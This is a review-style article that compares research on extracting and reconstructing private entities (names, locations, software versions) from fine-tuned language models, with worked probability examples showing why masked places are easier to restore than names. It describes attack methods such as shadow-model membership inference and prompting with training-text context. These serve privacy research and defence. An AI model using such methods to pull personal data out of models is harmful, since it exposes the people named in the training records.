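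The 2% is weak evidence that AnonCAT leaks, and it is not evidence that AnonCAT is safe either, because the attack was never tested on the records AnonCAT had learned from. A better experiment would test names from the hospital's own documents, keep all of a patient's files on the same side of the split and repeat the attack with an unmodified RoBERTa.

Sutton and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between UK and US records, but treat it as a difference in the kind of text. They also note that they tried to recover only names, and that addresses, ages and other details might be recoverable too. The study therefore can't show which types of entity leak most. It also doesn't show whether the attack would work on models that aren't built on the transformer, the design used in RoBERTa and most current language models.

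Even if the 2% were a real leak, an attacker would find it hard to use, because about 98 of every 100 first guesses are wrong and nothing marks the correct ones. The hospital also runs AnonCAT in a secure environment and restricts and monitors access to it.

### What differential privacy costs a de-identification model

Sutton and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of AnonCAT with differential privacy. The table gives each version's precision and recall in flagging identifiers, along with F1, which combines the two.

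| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| ε = 8 | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.769 |
| ε = 2 | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.636 | 0.699 | 0.653 |

The attack was most successful against the model without differential privacy, and its success fell as ε fell. But the differences were small, and with 236 test names a gap of one percentage point is only two or three names. The noise may also have lowered the success rate without removing any memorised names. It made AnonCAT worse at interpreting clinical text, so its hidden states probably contained less information that the attack model could use.

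For a de-identification model, lower recall is itself a privacy risk. Out of 1,000 identifiers, the ordinary model misses about 11 and the one with ε = 0.1 misses about 301. Those 301 would remain in the masked documents, where any reader could see them without an attack. Even at ε = 8, the model misses more than a fifth. According to Sutton and colleagues, the UK's data protection regulator has suggested that 95% accuracy would be acceptable for a de-identification model in a secure environment, and all three private versions are well below that.

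The loss might be smaller with more training data. Lukas and colleagues considered a set of annotated court cases too small for this kind of training, and the 560 hospital documents are less than half that number.

### Attacks on a model for court judgments

Reimer tests a masking model on text from the same source as its training data, which avoids one of the main problems in the AnonCAT study. The model combines Longformer, a transformer for long documents, with a layer that labels each token. Reimer trained it on 917 of the ECHR judgments in TAB, making only two passes over the data to limit memorisation and make the attacks harder.

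The first attacks are membership tests on complete judgments with the correct labels. The attacker trains several similar models, called shadow models, and compares their confidence on the judgment's identifiers with the target model's. The more successful of two methods, known as RMIA, also compares the judgment x with other judgments z:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

Here Pr(x | θ) is the target model's confidence on x, and Pr(x) is estimated from the average confidence of the shadow models. Suppose the target model's confidence is 0.96 on the Pashcroft judgment and 0.90 on another, while the shadow models average 0.90 on both. The ratio is then about 1.07. The attacker repeats this comparison with many other judgments. The more often the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the more likely it is that the Pashcroft judgment was in the training data.

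In the strongest version of the attack, half of the shadow models train on the judgment being tested. The best AUC was 63.5% when the model labelled each identifier with its type, and 69.1% when it gave every identifier the same label. The best attacks detected 7% of the training judgments with typed labels and 11% with the single label, while wrongly accepting 1% of other judgments. Surprisingly, the single label leaked more, and Reimer warns that random variation between runs could affect the results. The other method, LiRA, did no better than chance, with AUCs between 49% and 51%.

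An attacker without ECHR judgments can train the shadow models on other text. With Indian court judgments, the AUC fell to about 55%, mostly because these shadow models never trained on the judgment under test. Shadow models trained on ECHR judgments reached only 57% under the same restriction, so keeping similar documents secret would have given little extra protection in this test.

In the second experiment, Reimer tried to recover the masked text itself. The attacker puts a candidate into each gap of a masked judgment and reads the model's confidence that it belongs to the right type. One strategy picked candidates at random for 1,000 rounds. The other used an algorithm that increasingly favours candidates that received high confidence. Neither recovered any of the 71 masked items in the test document.

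One reason is that the list of candidate personal names had about 20,000 entries, so 1,000 guesses could cover at most 5% of it. But more guesses would probably not have solved the problem, because the model had learned to recognise types of entity. It can be equally confident that "Ottoline Pashcroft" and "Edmund Vask" are names, so its confidence gives the attacker almost no help in working out which one belongs in the gap.

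## Leakage rates for people, places, organisations and products

Where researchers compare types of entity, places leak at higher rates than people's names, but few studies measure several types in one experiment. Diera and colleagues give the fullest comparison, with seven types and a comparison with the base model, while Lukas and colleagues and Meng and colleagues each report a few types. Two other studies cover details that these leave out. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted personal details from models fine-tuned on Chinese legal texts. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) extracted software versions, e-mail addresses and network details from models fine-tuned on reports of cyberattacks.

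The table gives the share of entities that each attack recovered, with and without fine-tuning.

| Study, model and data | Task | Type | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diera and colleagues, BERT, Enron e-mails | Extraction | Countries and cities | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| | | Other locations | 15.4% | 20.5% |
| | | People | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| | | Organisations | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Diera and colleagues, BERT, blogs | Extraction | Countries and cities | 13.4% | 11.5% |
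| | | Other locations | 8.6% | 8.9% |
| | | People | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| | | Organisations | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Lukas and colleagues, GPT-2, ECHR judgments | Extraction | People (GPT-2 Large) | 23.0% | Excluded from the count |
| | | Organisations | 16.3% | Excluded from the count |
| | | Law case numbers | 14.1% | Excluded from the count |
| Meng and colleagues, four models, three datasets | Reconstruction | Locations and people | Locations higher | Not reported |
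| Hu and colleagues, Baichuan2 7B, Chinese legal texts | Extraction with prompts from similar files | All personal details together | 28.95% | 28.93% |
| Batan Arachchige and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, two sets of cyberattack reports | Extraction with prompts from the training text | Software versions | 19.4% and 20.4% | Not reported |
| | | E-mail addresses | 13.6% and 12.9% | Not reported |

Only rows from the same study and dataset are comparable. Extraction counts each different entity once, while reconstruction counts every mask, so a city that appears in a hundred documents counts a hundred times in reconstruction. This matters because places repeat more than people's names. In the blogs, the tagger found 298,607 mentions of countries and cities but only about 38,000 different ones, an average of roughly eight mentions each, compared with fewer than four for people's names.

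The models and their training also differ. The leakage rate for people was 23.0% in a model trained to write ECHR judgments, ten times the 2.3% in a model trained to sort Enron e-mails. Sample length doesn't explain the gap, since Diera and colleagues generated about 5 million tokens and Lukas and colleagues about 4 million.

### BERT trained to sort e-mails and blogs

Diera and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to sort 7,501 Enron e-mails into seven folders and 430,269 posts from a public collection of blogs written up to 2004 into 39 topics. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. Full fine-tuning could change every layer of the model, while partial fine-tuning changed only the last layer and the part that picks the category. A third version added differential privacy. The fully fine-tuned model sorted 87% of the test e-mails and 52% of the test posts correctly.

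A classifier outputs a category rather than text, so the researchers replaced the part that picks the category with the part that the original BERT uses to predict hidden words. They gave the model 100 characters of text followed by one hidden token. Once the model had filled in that token, they added another hidden token, and continued up to 256 tokens. They generated 20,000 texts this way for each model and type of prompt. An attacker would need a copy of the model to do the same.

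The prompts came from either random web pages or the test e-mails and posts. The researchers deleted the prompts from the output before searching it, so that an entity in a prompt would not count as a leak.

The researchers ran spaCy's tagger over the datasets to decide what to search for. Of the 18 types of entity it recognises, they kept the seven that seemed most likely to contain personal information: people, organisations, countries and cities, other locations, facilities, sums of money and other numbers. They dropped entities of three characters or fewer because many of these were tagging errors. The rates in the table come from the web prompts and also exclude every entity found in BERT's original training text.

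On Enron, the fully fine-tuned model produced a smaller share of each of the seven types than the base model. For the three types not in the table, the share fell from 1.7% to 0.4% for facilities, from 1.5% to 0.7% for sums of money and from 4.8% to 1.7% for other numbers. On the blogs, full fine-tuning raised the rates for people and for countries and cities, and slightly lowered the other five. Partial fine-tuning lowered all seven.

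### What BERT's results show about memorisation

Without any training on the Enron e-mails, the base model produced 28.1% of the countries and cities that should have appeared only in those e-mails. The fine-tuned model's rate of 22.5% is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

Diera and colleagues suspect that the entities both models produce are short and made of common word pieces, which a model can easily combine by chance. The prompts may also have helped, since a web page about Texas will lead almost any model to name Texan towns, some of which will also be in the e-mails. That would fit their finding that random web text drew out more entities than prompts from the test e-mails and posts did. They conclude that an attacker needs no knowledge of the training data. But the base model did about as well with the same web prompts, so the finding may be better evidence of how to get varied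 text out of BERT than of how to extract private data.

The experiment does not rule out that BERT memorised some entities, because the totals could hide a change in which entities the model produced. On Enron, the rates correspond to about 208 private countries and cities for the base model and 166 for the fine-tuned one. If the base model never produced 40 of those 166, those 40 would be candidates for memorisation even though the total fell. The paper does not report how many places both models produced.

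The fine-tuned model may also have become worse at generating text. Training for classification changes the layers that the word-predicting part relies on, and the researchers restored that part without adapting it. A model that generates less varied text will produce fewer entities of every type, whatever it has memorised. The partial version on Enron fits this explanation, since most of its layers were unchanged and its rates stayed close to the base model's (28.0% for countries and cities and 4.3% for people). The partial version on the blogs fits less well, because its rates fell further than those of the full version.

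The increases on the blogs are the study's best, though weak, evidence of memorisation. For people, the rise from 3.4% to 4.1% of 137,892 names amounts to about 970 names. Fine-tuning could have taught BERT those names, or it could have made BERT's writing more like a blog, with more first names and nicknames of every kind. Checking for names that occur only in posts left out of training would help to separate the two explanations. If the fine-tuned model also produced more of those, style would be the more likely cause. Diera and colleagues do not run this test, and they treat the overall difference between the models as negligible.

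Private entities that occur only once in the data leaked less often than private entities as a whole, but the difference was under one percentage point on Enron and under two on the blogs. Repetition seems to have a much weaker effect here than in GPT-2, but entities that occur once make up 67% of the private set on Enron and 83% on the blogs, so the two groups being compared largely overlap.

### Rates and counts

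A rate describes how exposed an average entity of one type is. It doesn't show how many entities leak, because some types are far more numerous than others. Multiplying each rate for the fully fine-tuned BERT by the number of private entities gives these approximate counts:

| Type | Private entities, Enron | Produced | Private entities, blogs | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,717 | 180 | 137,892 | 5,650 |
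| Organisations | 7,178 | 160 | 107,480 | 4,400 |
| Countries and cities | 739 | 170 | 17,781 | 2,380 |
| Other locations | 175 | 27 | 4,902 | 420 |
| Facilities | 230 | 1 | 7,137 | 180 |

On the blogs, the model was more than three times as likely to leak a country or city as it was to leak a person's name. But it produced about 5,650 names and about 2,800 places (countries, cities and other locations), because the blogs contain six times as many names. On Enron, the two counts were nearly equal, although the rate for countries and cities was almost ten times the rate for people.

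A person mentioned in the files needs the rate to know how likely their name is to leak, while an organisation working out how many people a leak affects needs the count. A statement such as "most of the leaked entities were names" is about counts, and it can be true even if the model leaks places at a much higher rate.

Neither figure separates memorisation from guessing. On the blogs, the base model already produced about 4,700 of the people's names and 2,050 of the countries and cities. Fine-tuning raised the rate by about a fifth for people and about a sixth for countries and cities, so most of the gap between the two types existed before fine-tuning.

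### Organisations and case numbers in court judgments

Lukas and colleagues remove the base model's output before counting, so their rates are better evidence of memorisation. They extracted 16.3% of the organisation names and 14.1% of the law case numbers from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the ECHR judgments without any defence.

The researchers do not state which size of GPT-2 these two figures come from. Recall for people's names in the same judgments ranged from 9.4% for GPT-2 Small to 23.0% for GPT-2 Large. If the figures come from GPT-2 Large, which the researchers use for their summary of the ECHR results, people's names leaked more than those of organisations, but if they come from GPT-2 Small, people's names leaked less.

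BERT produced the names of people and organisations at almost the same rate on both datasets, and these rates may reflect little memorisation. The available results therefore don't support a general ranking of the two.

The case numbers are a useful comparison because a model has little chance of guessing a long number correctly. GPT-2 leaked them at a rate close to that for organisations, which suggests that it learned real strings from the judgments. BERT recovered only 1.7% of the general numbers in the Enron e-mails, but many of those are ordinary quantities and have little in common with case numbers.

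### Locations, people and dates behind masks

Meng and colleagues compare reconstruction of locations, people and dates, the three types that occur more than 100 times in each of their datasets. Their R.R. attack restored locations well and people less well. Results for dates varied between datasets, probably because the dates differ in precision. The ECHR judgments often give the exact day, while the synthetic LLM-PC texts usually give only the year.

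The comparison does not show how much of the advantage for locations comes from fine-tuning, because the researchers report no accuracy by type for the base model. That model could have restored some of the larger cities without fine-tuning, as the base model did in the experiments on invented patients. R.R. also searches for organisations, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and other details, but the published comparison by type leaves them out.

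The mix of entity types can distort results about other factors, such as how often an entity occurs. In the LLM-PC texts, R.R. was most accurate on entities that occurred twice in a text, and accuracy fell as occurrences rose further, even though more occurrences give the attacker more context. Meng and colleagues found that people's names made up 35.6% of the entities that occurred twice and 81.8% of those that occurred six times.

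An example with invented rates shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that an attack restores 15% of names and 40% of everything else, however often they occur. Its overall accuracy would be 31% on entities that occur twice and 20% on those that occur six times, only because the second group contains more names. The same caution applies to R.R.'s overall scores for different datasets, which depend partly on the entity types in each dataset.

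Locations can also leak more than names without fine-tuning. *Topology Matters* (2025) describes tests on groups of AI agents that exchange messages, in which one agent tries to obtain private details held by another. With Llama 3.1 70B, times and similar details leaked most, followed by locations, then contact and network details and the identifiers of organisations. Names leaked far less, and social security and credit card numbers hardly at all. The paper attributes the low rate for names to the model's safety training. The agents held the details in their working memory, so the order reflects which details the model would repeat. Higher leakage of locations than names is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model memorised its training text.

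Further training can also change the rates by type. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, researchers fine-tuned their model on the Enron e-mails and then trained it on a public set of instructions, as a developer might before releasing a chatbot. Most of the personal details could still be extracted, but the reduction varied by type of entity. A developer who measures leakage by type before this stage would need to measure it again afterwards.

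### Legal records held by several organisations

Hu and colleagues studied federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their documents. Each organisation trains a copy on its own documents and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them and sends back a shared model. Courts, banks and hospitals could use this method when the law forbids them to pool their records.

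The researchers used Chinese legal texts to simulate five organisations. GPT-4o labelled the personal details in 36 categories, from names and birthdays to bank accounts and religious beliefs, and students checked a sample of the labels. The attacker was one of the five organisations. It followed the rules of the joint training but sought details that appeared in another organisation's files and not in its own.

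The attack relies on similarities between legal documents. The attacker copies the 50 tokens before each personal detail in its own files. It gives each of these 71,006 passages to the shared model 15 times, and the model generates up to ten tokens each time. A reply counts as a success if it begins with any of 8,870 personal details from the victim's files, no matter whom the detail belongs to.

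With these prompts, the attack recovered between 19.7% (a Chinese version of Llama 3) and 30.7% (Qwen3 8B) of the details. Adding shorter versions of every passage raised the total to about three million prompts, which recovered 56.2% with Qwen1 8B. The rate reached its highest level, 56.6%, when the attacker also trained its own copy of that model to produce personal details. Such a search takes about 45 million queries, of which roughly one in 9,000 yields a new detail.

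The attack recovered addresses, birthdays and names most often, workplaces and work histories less often, and medication records never. Hu and colleagues describe names, addresses and birthdays as particularly vulnerable, but they report each category's share of the recovered details, not the percentage of all names or addresses that they recovered. A category can have the largest share just because the files contain so many examples of it.

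The result for medication records partly reflects the scoring. The researchers note that these entries are often long passages of free text, which a model rarely reproduces word for word. Entries longer than the ten-token limit also could not count. A reply that named a patient's drug but left out the rest of the entry would have scored as a failure.

The scoring has the opposite effect for birthdays, because it counts any date that is someone's birthday in the victim's files as a success. Eighty years contain only about 29,000 dates, and a model that wrote 30,000 dates from that period at random would produce about 64% of them. When Furukawa and Oprea instead required the right birth date for a named person, 50 guesses succeeded at most 2.6% of the time.

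The comparison with the base model suggests that guessing explains most of the total. For Baichuan2 7B, the fine-tuned model produced 2,568 of the victim's details and the base model produced 2,566. They had 2,161 in common, so 407 came only from the fine-tuned model and 405 only from the base model. Hu and colleagues take the 407 as confirmation of memorisation. Without a repeated run for comparison, this evidence is weak, because the replies involve random sampling and two runs of the same model would also give somewhat different lists.

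The Qwen1 8B results give slightly more support for memorisation, with 682 details that only the fine-tuned model produced and 518 that only the base model did. These figures imply that the fine-tuned model produced 2,483 details in total, but the paper's main results give 2,034 for the same model and prompts, which would be fewer than the base model's 2,319.

The researchers also tried to avoid the problem by testing two models that they say had not seen Chinese legal documents in their original training. After a single round of federated fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B recovered 23.0% of the details and Llama 2 7B recovered 26.4%. They conclude that earlier exposure to the documents cannot explain their findings. That may be right, but a model can guess a common name or a plausible birthday without such exposure, and they give no results for these two models before fine-tuning. A further test points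 towards guessing. When they masked the labelled details in the training text and fine-tuned Qwen1 8B again, the attack still recovered 2,017 details, compared with 2,034 without masking.

### Software versions and product names

Product names appear to have no published leakage rate. The nearest measurement is for software versions, from Batan Arachchige and colleagues' work on cyberattack reports. Security teams have good reason to protect this information, because attackers can use a list of a company's unpatched software to decide where to start.

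The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two datasets. The first, APTQA, contains 5,093 questions and answers about software weaknesses, which GPT-4 generated from public reports on hacking campaigns. The second, CTI-MITRE, has 12,945 descriptions of attacks, each paired with the identifying code of a known attack technique. To extract details, the researchers removed the sensitive items from the training text and used the remaining text as prompts. Each model then generated up to 256 tokens, and the researchers counted exact matches with items in its training data.

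| Type of detail | APTQA | CTI-MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | 19.35% | 20.43% |
| Port numbers | 19.23% | 18.46% |
| Internet domains | 15.5% | 21.92% |
| E-mail addresses | 13.64% | 12.90% |
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 12.15% |

Software versions and port numbers (which identify services on a computer) leaked more than e-mail and IP addresses in both datasets. Batan Arachchige and colleagues think repetition is the likely cause, because common versions and ports appear in many records. But a model already trained on text about computers can also produce common ports without seeing these records, including their example of port 80, the standard port for websites. They report no rates for the base model, so we can't tell from the table what the models memorised during fine-tuning and what they had learned before it.

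Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on a public catalogue of software weaknesses that includes the affected products. A software version number that matches the private text could therefore have come from the catalogue. A fair comparison would require running the same attack on the model after it was trained on the catalogue but before it was trained on either of the two datasets.

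The similarity between the two columns is a further reason to doubt that the leaks came mainly from fine-tuning. The training loss covered only the model's answers. In CTI-MITRE the answer is a technique code, so the model was never trained to write the version numbers or e-mail addresses in the description. In APTQA the answers describe the weakness and can name the affected versions. If fine-tuning were the main source, one would expect clearly more software versions to leak from APTQA, but its rate was slightly lower.

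The number of items may also be small. In APTQA, the leakage rate for port numbers was 19.23% before the researchers added their defence and 1.92% afterwards, which would match 10 and 1 out of 52 items. If each type had about 52 items, a difference of five percentage points between two types would be only two or three items.

Software versions are a poor substitute for product names, because a version is a short number attached to a product that is usually well known. The entity taggers used in other studies have a class for products. Spacy's class covers objects, vehicles and foods, and the tagger found 992 product mentions in the Enron e-mails and 27,432 in the blogs. Diera and colleagues left products out of their extraction test because they were interested in types more likely to be personal. Lukas and colleagues include "product" among their 21 classes but report no separate rate for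 it. R.R. does not search for products.

A test of product names would need a comparison with the base model even more than a test of cities does, because almost any model can name a popular car or medicine. The names worth protecting are those of unannounced products, such as a tracking device described in Tarnbeck Freight's files. An average over all products would mix the two kinds, and famous products could easily account for most of the apparent leakage.

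## Why masked locations are easy to restore

In most of the available comparisons, attacks recover places at higher rates than people's names. Meng and colleagues suspect that R.R. shows this pattern because names vary enormously, while there are relatively few locations, and major cities such as New York and Los Angeles appear often and are easy to guess.

Masked locations may be easy to restore because there are few plausible answers and the most common ones account for many cases. Clues in the surrounding text may also help, as may the fact that places recur across records. Of these possible causes, only recurrence might make a model remember places better than names. The others would make places easier to restore even if the model remembered both equally well.

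### Fewer plausible answers

Private texts usually contain fewer different places than names. In the Enron e-mails that Diera and colleagues used, the tagger found about seven times as many different personal names as countries and cities.

In an experiment by Lukas and colleagues, an attacker using GPT-2 Large picked the right name much more often from a list of 100 candidates than from a list of 500. This is the best evidence that the number of possible answers matters, because only the length of the list changed between the two tests, not the model or its memory of the private text. A masked city often has a short list of candidates too, since only a few dozen towns would make sense in the sentence.

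How easily masked information can be restored depends on how the probability is spread over the possible answers, not only on how many there are. Furukawa and Oprea recovered birth dates much less often than e-mail addresses, although there are far fewer possible dates. Birth dates are hard to recover because they are all about equally likely, while an e-mail address often contains part of a name that the attacker already knows.

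### A few very common places

Suppose a masked town could be any of 1,000 towns, all equally likely. The best guess is then right 0.1% of the time. Now suppose one town accounts for 10% of the records and the other 999 share the rest. The best guess is now right 10% of the time, a hundred times as often.

Real places are more like the second case, which is why Furukawa and Oprea left New York City and Los Angeles out of their test. The remaining cities were still more concentrated in their legal data than in their medical data. When the attacker had a summary of the person's problem and 50 guesses, the base model found the city about 32% of the time in the legal data and 12% in the medical data. Fine-tuning added less in the legal data, where cities were already easier to recover, than in the medical data (4.4 percentage points compared with 7.9).

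This cause has the most direct support of the four, because the effect appears in a base model that was not trained on the private records. Some first names and surnames are common too, but a full name is rarer because it combines the two. If 2% of people were called John and 1% were called Smith, and the two were independent, only 0.02% would be called John Smith.

### Clues in the surrounding text

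In the sentence "Pashcroft took the ferry across the Mersey to her job in █████", most models will suggest Liverpool or Birkenhead for the masked word, because they learned about the river from public text. Clues to a masked person's name are rarely as strong. "Mr" rules out many first names and a nationality favours some surnames, but thousands of names remain possible.

Masked text can still contain clues to a location. In the sample passage that Meng and colleagues print with their attack, placeholders replace the dates and a person's name, but the Lucerne Court of Appeal remains visible, even though organisations and locations are both on their list of types to mask.

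*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that context matters. The researchers replaced random characters in clinical notes and e-mails, then asked language models to repair the text. At one noise level, GPT-4o mini restored 70% of the ordinary words in the clinical notes but only 18% of the sensitive ones, such as those in names and addresses. The researchers checked whether word frequency explained the difference and found no consistent association. They conclude that context matters more, because the rest of a sentence often determines an ordinary word but seldom a name. They did not test this explanation separately for cities.

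Furukawa and Oprea's medical data are evidence against this. Within 50 guesses, the base model found a person's city less often when given their training record with the personal details removed than when given only their name. If the records had contained many geographical clues, the base model should have done better with them. The value of context probably depends on the kind of text. A court judgment may mention a prison, a river and a regional court, while a question about a headache mentions none of these.

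### Places that recur across records

Places recurred more often than people's names in the blogs that Diera and colleagues used, and names that occurred more often leaked more from GPT-2. This may suggest, but does not show, that models memorise places better.

However, repeating a town across many people's records has a different effect from repeating one person's record many times. Suppose 300 of the law firm's clients live in Harrowmere. Fine-tuning teaches the model that Harrowmere is a likely home for any client, but does not strengthen the link between Harrowmere and Ottoline Pashcroft in particular. An attacker who guesses Harrowmere will often be right, even about clients whose files the firm left out of the training text.

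Clients' full names rarely become easier to restore in this way, because few clients share one. But the names of people who appear in many files, such as judges and doctors, may be as easy to restore as the names of towns. None of the comparisons by entity type separates the effect of a name appearing in many different records from the effect of a single record being repeated, so it is unclear how much the former matters.

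### The same memory, different leakage

A worked example shows how much the prior alone can do. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the true answer 20 times as likely relative to its rivals, whether the answer is a city or a name. If the prior is p, the probability after fine-tuning is

q = 20p / (20p + 1 − p)

where the denominator makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. A city with a prior of 10% rises to 2 / (2 + 0.9), or 69%. A name with a prior of 0.1% rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.999), or 2%.

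The attacker now samples 40 answers, the number of queries that R.R. makes for each entity. The chance that the true answer appears at least once is

1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰

This is almost 100% for the city and 55% for the name. The table adds three other invented priors.

| Prior | Share of samples after fine-tuning | Gain in percentage points | Appears in 40 samples, base model | Appears in 40 samples, fine-tuned model |
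|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 45 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10% (the city) | 69% | 59 | 98.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 16 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% (the name) | 2.0% | 1.9 | 3.9% | 55% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

For the name to reach 69% too, fine-tuning would have to multiply its odds against the other candidates by 2,220, which is 111 times the factor needed for the city. An attack can therefore restore cities well even if the model has learned very little about who lives where.

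Whether the city or the name leaked more also depends on the measure, even though fine-tuning had exactly the same effect on both. In a single sample, the city gains 59 percentage points and the name gains 1.9. In a list of 40 samples, the city gains less than two points, because the base model would have produced it anyway, while the name gains 51.

The example simplifies a real attack by assuming that the samples are drawn independently from the model's full range of answers. R.R. samples each token only from the most likely options, which together hold 80% of the probability. A name with a 2% probability may begin with a token outside that group and so never appear, which means the real gap could be wider. The example also assumes that fine-tuning strengthens names and places equally, which the existing comparisons by entity type do not test.

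### When inference is just good guessing

If a city was likely all along, restoring it may reveal nothing about the private text. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raise this objection to attribute inference in general. Imputation is the statistician's practice of filling in missing values from known ones. An attacker who imputes chooses

t̂ = arg max over t of Pr(t | v)

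where v stands for the known details of a record and t for the possible values of the unknown one. An attacker who uses attribute inference can also consult a model trained on that record. If this second attacker does no better, the model has given nothing away.

Jayaraman and Evans tested the argument on tabular data, not text. One table held 925,128 patient records from Texas hospitals and the other about 1.7 million US census records. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each table, then tried to infer details such as a patient's ethnicity, which had two possible values. Imputation was right 72% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common value. Three attacks that used only the model's output were right 58% to 64% of the time. An attack that combined the output with imputation was right 74% of the time.

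The model was more useful to an attacker who could see its internal activity and knew little about the population. In a harder test, the attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a group of 10,000, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

| Similar records the attacker already had | Imputation | Attack on the model's internal activity |
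|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 49% |
| 500 | 39% | 52% |
| 50 | 24% | 47% |

An attacker with 5,000 similar records did better without the model. With only 50, the model nearly doubled the attacker's precision.

Even then, the model seems to have revealed patterns in the population rather than facts about individual patients. In each run, the attack correctly identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have classified as non-Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, but the attack still identified about 23 of them. In a separate test on models trained with differential privacy, the attack was about as precise for patients outside the training data (48%) as for those in it (49%).

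The main reply to the objection is that a correct guess can still harm someone. Jayaraman and Evans accept this and note that the source of an inference makes no difference to the person it harms. Pashcroft is in danger if a violent former partner finds out that she lives in Harrowmere, whether the model memorised her file or learned where the firm's clients tend to live. Jayaraman and Evans also reject the view that statistical inference is harmless "science" when the population data are not public. A model that reveals where a clinic's patients live discloses information about the clinic, even if it has not memorised any individual patient's data.

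The remedy depends on the source. Pashcroft can keep the model from memorising her file by leaving it out of the training text, but the model could still make inferences from other people's files.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that membership inference threatens privacy only if it significantly changes what the attacker already believed. By this standard, the guessable city in the worked example is the more serious leak. An attacker who goes from 10% to 69% sure of the city can act on the answer, while one who goes from 0.1% to 2% sure of the name will still almost certainly be wrong.

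The objection is strongest for countries and large cities, which an attacker can often guess from general knowledge. It is much weaker for an unusual full name such as "Ottoline Pashcroft", which an attacker could not infer from information about the firm's other clients.

### Why subtraction does not isolate memory

Many studies try to answer the objection by subtracting the base model's success rate. How well this works depends on whether the base model is the right comparison. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, describe an attacker who infers the sex of construction workers from an anonymised dataset and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone could do as well by always guessing "male". The attack looks like a serious leak when it is compared with a guess that ignores occupation and is right half the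 time.

Later research showed that a well-known 2014 study of a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin used too weak a baseline. The study's attack seemed to improve on guessing by 22% when the guesses used only how common each value was, but the improvement was 3% when compared with the same attack on patients outside the training data. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, also recommends comparing attribute inference with guesses from overall frequencies and from related details. For a masked city, these details could include a river or a court.

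A base model can use those clues, but its predictions don't reflect what is typical of the private dataset. Francis and Wagner's approach would instead set the baseline with a model fine-tuned on everyone's records except the target's. Suppose that the base model gives Harrowmere a probability of 0.1%, a model fine-tuned on every file except Pashcroft's gives it 10%, and a model fine-tuned on all the files gives it 69%. Subtracting the base model's figure gives an apparent leak of almost 69 percentage points, but about ten of those points come from other clients' files. COVA's discount for common answers removes some of this effect, because it compares two prompts to the same fine-tuned model.

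Even with the right baseline, a difference in percentage points depends on the prior. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the true answer by 20, the difference is largest when the prior is about 18%. Two cities can therefore show different gains even if the model has learned both equally well.

A malfunctioning base model can also distort the result. When Furukawa and Oprea repeated their attack on a version of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions, the base model sometimes produced too few valid cities when given only a name. Subtracting its low score made the leak look large, even though the fine-tuned model recovered fewer cities within 50 guesses from the name alone than when the attacker knew more.

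Averages can hide the people at greatest risk. Francis and Wagner describe an attack on 2010 US census data that appeared to infer people's race or ethnicity from their age, sex and census block. Predicting the majority group in each block worked better. But when researchers at the Census Bureau later looked only at residents outside the majority, they could infer the race or ethnicity of 0.3% of the population with 95% precision. Francis and Wagner therefore rank guesses by the attacker's confidence and measure precision at different levels of recall. In their experiments, more than a quarter of the attacks posed a risk by this measure but not by the older one.

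The same could happen with locations. If most clients live in large cities that the base model can guess, the average gain could be low even if the gain is high for the few who live in small villages. A correct location also narrows the search most for those few.

### Countries, cities and streets

Masked locations vary widely in how hard they are to restore. In a court judgment, a masked country is often obvious from the laws and courts the text mentions, but it reveals little about the applicant. A city reveals more, and a street address may identify one household.

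Each extra level of detail lowers the prior:

Pr(street and city) = Pr(city) × Pr(street | city)

If the city in the worked example has 2,000 equally likely streets, a particular street has a prior probability of 0.005%. Fine-tuning with the same effect as before raises this to about 0.1%, so the street appears in 40 samples only about 4% of the time, compared with 55% for the name. A masked street can therefore be much harder to restore than a masked name, even in a city that almost any model would guess.

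The experiment with damaged text supports part of this ordering. In the 2014 i2b2 clinical notes, Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that models restored streets less often than cities and states. They attribute this to cities and states being a small, familiar set, whereas a street combines a number with an often uncommon name. Models also restored the names of hospitals and other facilities more often than streets, probably because these names follow a pattern. People's full names were harder to restore than single names at every noise level.

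These results concern noisy prompts, not fine-tuned models. The researchers did not train the models on the private notes, and the prompts still contained some of the original characters, which a blacked-out mask would hide. At the noise level the researchers recommend for GPT-4o mini, each character has about a 72% chance of surviving.

An entity's length could also account for much of the difference. At that noise level, all ten letters of "Harrowmere" would survive 4% of the time, and all 16 characters of "14 Cordwainer Lane" would survive 0.6% of the time. These rates exclude any corrections based on the model's knowledge of towns or streets. Facility names are often long too, so the results for facilities suggest that length is not the only factor.

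### When a place is as hard to restore as a name

A location should be no easier to restore than a name when it has the same prior probability as the name, the text contains no clue to it and it occurs in only one record. This would often be true of a hamlet or a private care home with an unusual name. A name can also be as easy to restore as a city if it belongs to a judge who appears in hundreds of files or to one of five employees at a small company.

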